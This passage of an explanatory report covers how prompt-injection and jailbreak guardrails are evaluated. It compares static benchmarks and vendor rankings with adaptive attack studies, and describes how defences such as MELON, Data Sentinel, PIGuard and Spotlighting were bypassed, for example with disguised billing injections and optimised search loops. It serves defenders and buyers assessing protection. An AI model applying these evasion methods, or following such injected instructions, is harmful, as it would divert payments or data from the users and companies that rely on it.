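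Young suspects that developers trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that he cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder or different in style. It is also debatable whether some of them are attacks. In one, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access a company's supplier database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, and a guardrail that receives only the text cannot verify the claim.

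The smaller IBM model blocked 49.9% of the harmful prompts and explicitly allowed only 12.5%. Most of the remaining replies were apparently not readable verdicts, and Young counted them as errors. In about 11% of all its responses, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Whether an unreadable verdict lets an attack through depends on the plumbing. A program that fails closed would have held those messages, along with some harmless ones.

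Young did not test commercial guardrail services, because their terms restrict this kind of testing. He also left out non-English prompts and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. His new prompts were a held-out test, meaning the developers had never seen them, but the test was still static.

### Other languages and the rest of the agent

Many tests, including PINT, Young's study and PIDS-Bench, use only English prompts, so their scores may not apply to an international company. In Alice's test, Amazon's Bedrock had an F1 of 0.56 overall, but 0.38 in French, 0.23 in Dutch and 0.01 in Chinese. Alice's own detector scored between 0.78 and 0.79 in those three languages. Alice competes with Amazon, but a buyer could easily check the comparison by translating a few hundred prompts.

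Most of these benchmarks also test the guardrail by itself. They count an attack as successful if the guardrail labels it harmless, whether or not it would have done any damage. In a complete agent, an attack that the guardrail misses may still fail because the model does not follow it. In other cases, an attack that the guardrail would have recognised never reaches it, as with the file edits that bypassed the classifier in Claude Code. A detection rate can therefore understate or overstate how well the whole system is protected.

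Shire and Kim defend testing the detector alone. They point out that when an attack on a complete system fails, the result does not show whether the detector or the model stopped it, and it leaves out the harmless messages the detector blocked. This is a good reason to test detectors separately when comparing them. But the company with the e-mail assistant wants to know whether an outsider can change a supplier's bank details, and a detector's score does not show that.

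Performance on text may also be a poor guide to performance on an agent's actions. WashU Engineering's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* describes tests in which a detector called PIGuard did well on injections in e-mails and tables. In the same tests, the guardrails still had difficulty detecting faulty function calls, which are the requests an agent makes to use its tools.

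### Who publishes the rankings

GuardBench is a useful case because its creator, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not sell guardrails. Bassani and Sanchez presented *GuardBench* at a conference in November 2024. The benchmark combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and includes prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

When the Centre's researchers launched a public leaderboard, IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. This is better evidence than a ranking made by IBM, because IBM did not design the test and its models did well in languages that their guardrail training had not covered. Holding six places is less impressive than it sounds, though, because a vendor can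 enter as many versions as it likes.

The leaderboard's 86% is an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A guardrail could miss 24% of harmful prompts and still score 86% if nearly all its alarms were correct. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B placed third on the leaderboard but seventh of ten in Young's test. The two tests used different prompts and metrics, and a model's rank in one does not predict its rank in the other.

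IBM also described GuardBench as a measure of how well guardrails detect jailbreak attempts. A year after presenting the benchmark, the Centre published *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The paper calls this kind of robustness "largely unexplored" and reports that simple changes to a prompt could evade most of the 15 guardrails tested.

Vendors that run their own comparisons tend to win them. Alice came first by F1 in its own test. Another detector, Deepset, caught more attacks (95.5% against 82.6%), and Microsoft's Azure service had fewer false positives (2.8% against 5.4%). The ranking is defensible because Deepset flagged 77% of harmless prompts and Azure missed almost three-quarters of the attacks, but Alice chose the metric and the prompts. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* also places the vendor's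 product ahead of Lakera Guard. Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems, and Waibl and colleagues note that its own products lead most of the categories.

None of this requires cheating, because a company naturally builds its benchmark around the attacks it knows about, which are also the ones it designed its product to stop. Some vendors make their results easier to check. Guardrails AI says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has released its data and code. Constellation Network documents its datasets and measures how much near-duplicate prompts inflate its scores. However, competitors can train on a published dataset. Lakera avoids this by keeping PINT private, but then outsiders cannot examine the labels.

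Companies that sell attack testing have the opposite incentive, because a high failure rate gives customers a reason to hire them. Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts* lists "100% Evasion Success" among its main findings. The figure applies to some attacks against several guardrails, but a reader might easily mistake it for the usual result. Alice has both incentives. It ranks its own detector first, and it promotes a test in which half the images produced by 14 other models were unsafe. It also promotes a white paper on how customer-service agents fail and how its product can help. Academic researchers also benefit from finding a dramatic gap, but they usually publish enough detail for readers to examine it, as Young did.

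A sponsored benchmark falls somewhere between a vendor's own test and an independent one. Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with Nvidia, whose models were among those tested. The firm says it did the analysis independently, and it published the instructions it gave each model. It averaged F1 over three datasets with equal weight, so one with 450 prompts counted as much as one with 5,083. This was a reasonable way to keep the largest dataset from dominating, but a different weighting could have changed the models' ranking.

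Independent retests avoid the conflict of interest, but they share the other limits of static tests. Waibl and colleagues took their injection prompts from two public datasets, which vendors could have trained on. One of the datasets, from the company deepset, is too easy for modern guardrails, according to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*.

Their conclusions can also become outdated quickly. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reported that, when asked whether a question was harmful, general-purpose models largely outperformed the guardrails on the market. A year later, in BELLS-O, the best guardrails matched the best general-purpose models at detecting plainly harmful content. Two guardrails also beat every general-purpose model at detecting prompt injections, though the testers had asked the general-purpose models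 to look for harm, not injections.

### What static benchmarks are good for

Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* argues that developers have overfitted to every public injection benchmark "to the point of becoming uninformative". This claim, made while Lakera was promoting its own private benchmark, is too strong. In Young's test, a community version of LlamaGuard blocked 4.5% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen3Guard blocked 82%. A buyer can reject that version of LlamaGuard based on this result, without paying anyone to attack it.

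A low detection rate is reliable evidence of weakness because an adaptive attacker can also send the stored prompts. If those prompts would serve the attacker's purpose, being free to revise them should produce results at least as good. A high detection rate is less reliable evidence of strength. It is closer to a best case, and several defences with excellent scores on stored prompts later failed against adaptive attacks.

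Static benchmarks are also cheap to run and easy to repeat. Artificial Analysis ran the same 7,232 prompts through every model, so differences in the scores could not come from one product facing easier attacks. Shire and Kim published checksums, short codes computed from each file, so later testers can confirm they are using identical data. An adaptive attack is harder to repeat because its course depends on the attacker's skill and how the defence responds.

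Because a benchmark is repeatable, a company that has already bought a guardrail can also use it to catch regressions, just as real attack samples are used in an integration suite. If the detection rate drops from 95% to 80% after an update, that is a warning even if 95% was never a good estimate of protection. The company should include harmless messages from its own mail in the test, since an update that catches more attacks may also start quarantining invoices.

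## What happens to a defence when attackers adapt to it?

Defences that stop nearly all stored attacks usually fail once someone designs an attack for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (inputs that users write to get a model to do what its developer forbids). For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

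### Assume the attacker knows the design

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses everything known about the defence, and only the threat model limits them. If the developers then change the defence, the earlier result no longer applies and someone has to attack the new version.

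A static test measures how often one attack, chosen in advance, succeeds against a defence. A company's real exposure is the success rate of the most effective attack the threat model allows. A developer who tunes the defence against the chosen attack may lower that attack's success rate without reducing the company's real exposure.

Attackers can also switch methods. Athalye and colleagues suggest running several attacks and counting the best result for each input. Suppose one attack achieves five of ten goals against the e-mail assistant and a second achieves the other five. Each has an ASR of 50% by goal, but an attacker who tries both achieves all ten.

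The assumption that the attacker knows the design is much older than AI. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. An army can replace a stolen key more easily than a cipher that thousands of people already use. Prompt injection researchers have adopted the same rule. For example, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. This is plausible for the e-mail assistant, because an attacker can often download or buy the same guardrail and practise on it.

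### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned to test this way on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier misclassifies it. Attackers usually find the alteration by computing a gradient, which measures how the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed a little. They adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and repeat, sometimes thousands of times.

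Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on making the gradient useless rather than on making the classifier harder to fool. One of these, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of on/off switches. The switches flip abruptly, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. When the encoding's developers attacked a classifier that used it, the classifier still got 50% of images right. Athalye and colleagues instead computed the gradient from a smooth approximation of the switches, and accuracy fell to 0% with image alterations of the same size.

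The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They failed to disprove the claims made for the other two defences, both of which trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better of these classified 47% of images correctly under attack, a modest but real result, so defences do not always fail adaptive tests.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although almost all had been through an adaptive test of some kind. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were consistently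 simpler than those the developers had tried. Twelve of the 13 teams acknowledged the results, and the other did not reply.

A buyer should therefore ask what a vendor means by "adaptive". A vendor that runs a published attack tool with its default settings against its own guardrail has done roughly what those developers did.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. Attacks on language models have since weakened that conclusion.

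### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They took 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's result contains a planted instruction. Half of the instructions would harm the user directly, for instance by making a payment, and half would steal data. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool. For data theft, the agent had to fetch the data and then send it.

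The two agents tested were built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. With no defence, the stored attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The eight defences included two detectors, a warning in the agent's instructions, markers around the tool's result, paraphrasing of incoming text and extra training. Most of them lowered the rate for the Vicuna agent, and extra training lowered it to 12%.

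Zhan and colleagues then used gradients to compute a string of text for each case and defence, and added that string to the planted instruction. The attack success rate rose above 50% for every defence they tried on either agent. For the Llama agent, that is more than five times the rate when it had no defence and faced only the stored attacks.

Zhan and colleagues compared two gradient attacks on the same defence, which shows how much of the effect comes from adapting. Strings computed with gradients often look like gibberish, so the defence blocks text that is too improbable. It caught 65% of the strings from the first attack, which was not adapted to the defence. When they switched to a method that produces more natural text, it caught 1%, and the ASR rose from 24% to 76% on the Vicuna agent and from 22% to 61% on the Llama agent. A tester who had run only the first attack would have thought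 the defence fairly good.

In their experiment, Zhan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete access to the agent, the defence and their instructions. They tested one defence at a time and did not measure how often the defences disrupted ordinary work. The models were also small, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that found gradient-based attacks less effective on larger and newer models. The experiment alone therefore does not show whether an attacker without that access could do as well against a stronger model.

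### Four ways to attack a defence

Nasr and colleagues studied that question seven months later. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the products they attacked, Model Armor, is Google's. They published the paper in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

Attackers can be grouped by three levels of access to a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states and compute gradients. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the numerical scores the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker can send inputs but sees only the final answer.

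Whatever access the attacker has, the attack repeats four steps: propose, score, select and update. Suppose a tester wants the e-mail assistant to forward a contract to an outside address. The tester proposes a batch of messages and runs them through a copy of the assistant. Each message is scored on how close it came to succeeding, based for example on the guardrail's confidence that it was an attack and whether the model began to comply. The tester selects the most promising messages and uses them to update the method that produces the next batch. In a static test, the tester proposes and scores only once, using someone else's messages.

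The scores matter because a tester who learns only that a message failed can do little better than guess at the next attempt. In one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues therefore fed back the target's response and a grade from 1 to 10 assigned by a separate model.

They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks work as they do on images, but text consists of separate words and word fragments, so a small step in the right direction may not correspond to any actual text. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable and used them against only one defence.
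- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. The attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence, which is Kerckhoffs's assumption applied literally.
- Search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model rewrite the best of them, a few at a time. The attacking model itself does not change. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
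- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges, could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and could try again as often as they liked. Nobody told them which defences were running, if any.

Automated attackers sometimes score well without succeeding. Against the StruQ defence, the attacking model learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score without showing whether the defence worked. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

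### Static and adaptive results

The 12 defences use prompting, training, filtering or secret knowledge. Secret-knowledge defences, such as MELON, rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. Among the prompting defences, Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MetaSecAlign, a training defence, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist injections.

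Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks with planted instructions. The static test used one standard attack template from the benchmark. The ASRs below are counted per goal, so a search is successful if any of its attempts worked. The first three columns of figures are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The last column is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

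| Type | Defence | User tasks completed | ASR, static | ASR, search | ASR, search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | not applicable |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
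| Filtering | Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini has no static column because every entry would be zero, including the one for no defence. A vendor could have tested that model with a product that did nothing and truthfully reported that no attack in the static test succeeded. But search attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the same undefended model.

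The paper's summary of the prompting defences contrasts static attack success rates "as low as 1%" with adaptive rates above 95%. The figures are accurate, but they make the fall look steeper than it usually was. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which had a static rate of only 5% by itself. On Gemini, Spotlighting only cut the static rate from 30% to 28%. MetaSecAlign by itself gives a clearer contrast. Its developers reported 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with their template, and their search attack reached 96%.

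GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models, and with Spotlighting it resisted the search in just over half the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues make the plausible but untested prediction that a larger budget, used for instance to run several searches in parallel, would have raised the ASR here too.

PIGuard looks like the strongest of the filters on Gemini, at 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, down from 74% without it. A filter that blocks so much ordinary work will also block some attacks by accident, so PIGuard might lose its lead if its developers tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

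The other four defences faced different tests. RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, failed in 98% of cases against reinforcement learning and 96% against the gradient attack. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed in every case, as did StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Against Data Sentinel, a secret-knowledge defence, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the one it was given. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

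These rates are not a ranking of the defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable, because they followed each developer's test procedure where they could and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard measure different things. Comparisons within the table are fairer because the scenarios and the search method were the same, but the results of a search vary a good deal from run to run.

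### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also compared the contest with the automated search on 29 scenarios used in both. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one.

A typical person isn't necessarily better than the search, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two.

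Most individual submissions in the contest failed. On one challenge that used Spotlighting with xAI's Grok 4, only 2.7% succeeded. A low ASR by attempt can be falsely reassuring, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Rates by attempt also depend heavily on who submits the attacks. On the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the guardrail than without it for five of the six models. The guardrail is very unlikely to have made the attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects which people tried each version and what they had already learned.

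### Why each type failed

Prompting defences emphasise the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. But an attacker can present the malicious action as a necessary part of that request, and the emphasis can then lead the model to comply. RPO instead failed because it did not generalise beyond the known attacks its developers had optimised the prompt against. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them.

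The training defences had a similar weakness. Their developers generated attacks, trained the model to resist them, and hoped that it would also resist other attacks. Most of the successful attacks posed as system instructions, which the models still tended to trust. Work on image classifiers had already shown that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection. The method that withstood attack in 2018 generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training.

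Filters have to classify a text with little information about its context. Many of the injections that got past them looked like ordinary office notes about a policy or a routine procedure, so a stricter threshold would have quarantined real notes too. The attacks still got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters.

Data Sentinel tests incoming text by giving a model a secret word and instructing it to repeat the word and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control. The attack that beat Data Sentinel redefined what the user's task meant rather than overriding the instruction to repeat the word, so the model could pass the check and still do what the attacker wanted.

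MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the material. If the agent calls the same tool in both runs, the call probably came from the material and not the user. Without being told how MELON worked, the search got past it in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B by finding injections that happened to take effect only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description, it quickly found a way to make the two runs differ deliberately, and the ASR rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the ASR by 19 percentage points, a meaningful reduction but far less than a defence that relies on secrecy needs.

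Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those defences could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore provide little evidence about safeguards that rely on enforced rules.

### Would a real attacker do this?

Critics of adaptive testing object that researchers give themselves advantages that real attackers lack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers have no access to the gradients of systems that detect intruders on computer networks, and that these systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. The paper also cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade such a system.

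The point about gradients has little force against Nasr and colleagues, since neither their search nor the people in the contest used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who does without them, making random changes to a file and keeping whichever works best. Both studies of agents tested the Protect AI detector. Zhan and colleagues beat it with gradients and full access, and Nasr and colleagues beat it with search, so its weakness did not depend on either method.

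The point about queries is harder to dismiss. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. The contest's players could read the agent's reasoning. An attacker who emails a company's accounts department sees none of this, and a hundred failed attempts might well attract attention. They would have to practise on a private copy of the assistant and hope the attack also worked on the real one. It often might, since Kurakin and colleagues write that attacks produced by reinforcement learning against one model seem to transfer reasonably well to others. But the company's own settings and permissions could still defeat an attack that worked on the copy, so the published attack success rates probably overstate what this outsider would achieve on the first try.

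Attackers need less and less skill to adapt to a defence. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers had ordinary AI coding assistants, such as Claude Code, read the code of three defences, Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants worked out the defences' hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks to exploit them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. By November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues had a group of cooperating AI agents that found successful injections in 34% of scenarios even against the most robust model they tested.

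Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker's computing power in a test is meaningless, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. One of their examples, from 2018, is a defence that randomly resized each image before classifying it. Its developers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one that worked across the random sizes, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption. But a defence does not have that kind of security if a cluster of rented processors can break it in 24 hours.

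This reply is right about whether a defence can be broken, but a buyer may also want to know how much effort breaking it takes, since a criminal can always pick an easier target. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure this, but their query counts suggest that the defences added little effort. A successful search needed a median of 13 queries on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. No defence added as many as 60 queries to the median on any model they tested. These figures leave out failed searches, so they understate the protection somewhat, but software can send 60 messages to a practice copy in very little time.

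Nasr and colleagues do not conclude that companies should remove their filters, which are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. For the e-mail assistant, a filter would still be worth having against copied injection messages sent to thousands of addresses at once. But the company should not count on it to stop an attacker who has targeted its accounts department and has a week to work on the attack.

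## When does a failed attack count as evidence of protection?

A failed attack is evidence of protection only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against a weaker defence. Suppose again that a buyer thinks the odds are 5 to 3 that a guardrail is weak rather than strong, and that a tester's attack gets past weak guardrails 80% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the attack fails, the odds move to 1 to 2.7, so the guardrail is more likely to be strong than weak. But if the attack gets past even weak guardrails only once in 300 tries, its failure barely changes the odds.

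Testers rarely know these probabilities, but they can check for the usual reasons an attack fails against a weak defence. The attack may not work on the underlying model, or it may not suit the defence. The tester may have stopped too early or relied on one kind of attacker, and the scoring may have missed some successes.

### Attacks that fail with no defence installed

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against indirect prompt injection on five models. It began with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. It measured the attack success rate (ASR) over 389 cases, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal.

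On Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the attack template succeeded in one case (0.3%) with no defence installed. With nine of the ten defences, the attack success rate was 0.0% or 0.3%, and none of them could have done much better or worse. With the tenth, a filter from Protect AI, the rate was 2.8%, higher than with no defence. That filter deletes sentences it flags as suspicious, which perhaps made the remaining text look more innocent.

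An adaptive attack does not necessarily solve this problem. The one that Ma and colleagues developed succeeded in only 1.8% of cases on Haiku with no defence, so its low success rates against defended versions mostly reflect Haiku's own resistance and provide very little evidence about the defences. To compare defences, a tester needs a model that the attack can beat.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports one result that fails this check and one that passes. The method, also called RAISED, trains a model to behave as though an injected instruction were absent. On Google's Gemma 4 12B, the basic attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded 1.0% of the time before the training and 0.0% after it, which is very weak evidence of protection. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, which is informative, at least about static attacks. Readers can tell the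 two results apart because the paper prints the undefended rate next to the defended one.

An attack can also fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry it out. Ma and colleagues left out one of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. A tester who checked only whether the attack succeeded would have counted all of those cases as resisted attacks.

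### Attacks that do not suit the defence

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to produce new injections for each combination of model and defence. It works in rounds:

1. The software tries some existing injections and ranks them by how often they succeed.
2. A separate AI model, the optimiser, reads the ranking and suggests why each injection worked or failed and what type of defence might be running.
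3. The optimiser writes one new injection, usually by revising or combining the best ones so far.
4. The software puts the new injection where the agent will read it, counts how many different user requests it hijacks, and adds it to the ranking.

After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new injection. The optimiser has information about the general types of defence from published research, but not about which one it faces. Its only feedback is the number of successes. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic because a criminal who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive.

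The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an older model that injections easily hijack.

| Type | Defence | User tasks completed | ASR, static | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| Prompting | Reminder | 68% | 39% | 40% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 63% | 54% | 49% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 44% | 0% | 28% |
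| Filtering | Protect AI | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| Filtering | DataFilter | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Restricting actions | Progent | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| Restricting actions | DRIFT | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| Restricting actions | CaMeL | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Restricting actions | ROPE | 60% | 6% | 4% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through more than a quarter of the new ones. In one example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted the money sent to a different account. The static version addressed the agent directly, and PIGuard removed most of it. AutoDojo's version presented the different account as ordinary billing information. PIGuard left it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. The company with the e-mail assistant faces much the same risk.

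AutoDojo did worse than the static template in several rows. Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections, but a real attacker could use the template whenever it worked better. The higher of the two rates is therefore the better estimate of exposure, though it is still a minimum.

The column for completed tasks matters too. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 26% of its users' tasks, down from 67%, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was no longer doing much. Progent and ROPE kept the ASR in single figures and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, which is a more useful result for a buyer. A defence can also stop an agent from doing most of its work without making it safe. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, an agent protected by the Protect AI filter completed 1.7% of its tasks, yet AutoDojo still hijacked it in 19% of cases.

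The wording of users' requests also affects the results. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases where the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The 54% figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases. Still, a test made up of precise requests will probably make a defence look stronger than it is in practice, where staff may tell an e-mail assistant to deal with the morning's mail.

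Ma and colleagues also gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of tries. The best of the four hijacked the undefended GPT-4o-mini in 23% of cases, less than half the rate of the static template. Against DataFilter, the highest success rate among the four was 5.7%, compared with 13% for the template and 33% for AutoDojo. A vendor could have used any of these four attacks and truthfully reported that DataFilter kept the adaptive ASR below 6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the four attacks, because their developers had used larger budgets, and at least two of them did better when Ma and colleagues gave them those larger budgets.

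McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between conventional and tailored jailbreaks in *STACK*. The team, which included researchers from the safety organisation FAR.AI, built a layered safeguard in which classifiers screen both the user's request and the model's answer. They tested it with ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with catastrophic misuse. Conventional jailbreaks had an ASR of 0%. An attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded 71% of the time, and a version developed without access to the target system succeeded 33% of the time. If the team had tested only conventional attacks, the safeguard would have appeared almost perfect.

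Knowledge of the defence helps an attacker only if the attacker uses it well. When Ma and colleagues gave their optimiser PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 28% to 23%, because the optimiser concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored. Nasr and colleagues had earlier found that a full description of the MELON defence raised the ASR. A tester should therefore try the attack both with and without inside information and report the higher rate.

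*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that responds differently to these two kinds of failure. It first rewrites an injection in ten styles. If none of them works, it makes the wording subtler when the defence has caught the injection, and more forceful when the model has ignored it. In tests on the small model Qwen3-4B with no defence, the attack succeeded on 99% of samples across 13 datasets, mostly question answering and summarising.

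A strong fixed attack succeeded 4% of the time against PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected text, while the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time. For SecAlign++, which retrains the model to resist injections, the rates were 7% and 21%. The adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time on the undefended model, so the drop to 21% is good evidence that SecAlign++ protects against this attacker. But SecAlign++ also lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 58%, and the attacker was a small model. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a more thorough search nearly always beat MetaSecAlign, which was built with the SecAlign++ recipe.

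### Stopping too early

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much difference extra attempts make. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios, such as assessing a supplier's questionnaire or listing the tasks agreed at a meeting. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

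In the first round, the attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% in their conference abstract, which they later revised.) The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so even the fifteenth-round rates are not upper limits.

The attackers did better because they learned, not just because they had more tries. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 attempts per contest but let only some of them see their earlier attempts and the replies. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. A static test with 15 times as many messages might therefore have found no weakness.

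A tester can plot the ASR against the number of attempts to judge whether the attack budget was large enough. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's ASR was 26% after two rounds, 28% after six and 31% after twelve. The banking and messaging tasks had levelled off by the sixth round, but the travel tasks had not. Even a flat curve shows only that one method has stopped improving. Nasr and colleagues ran longer searches that beat the same filter far more often, though on a different model.

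Some testers save effort by reusing attacks that worked on another system. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful message sequences three times against each of the three defenders. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the defender they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials against a different one. A developer who tests a new product with attacks collected elsewhere should therefore expect most of them to fail, even if the product is weak. Relying on a single attempt is also risky, since a third of the replays failed against the defender that the same attack had already beaten.

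### Who does the attacking

The choice of attacker can change a result as much as the choice of defence. In 105 contests each against Opus, GPT-5.4 won 3 (2.9%) and another copy of Opus won 15 (14.3%). A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 would have reported the lower attack success rate. Together, the three attackers produced about twice as many distinct successful messages as the best single attacker, although this took three times as many contests.

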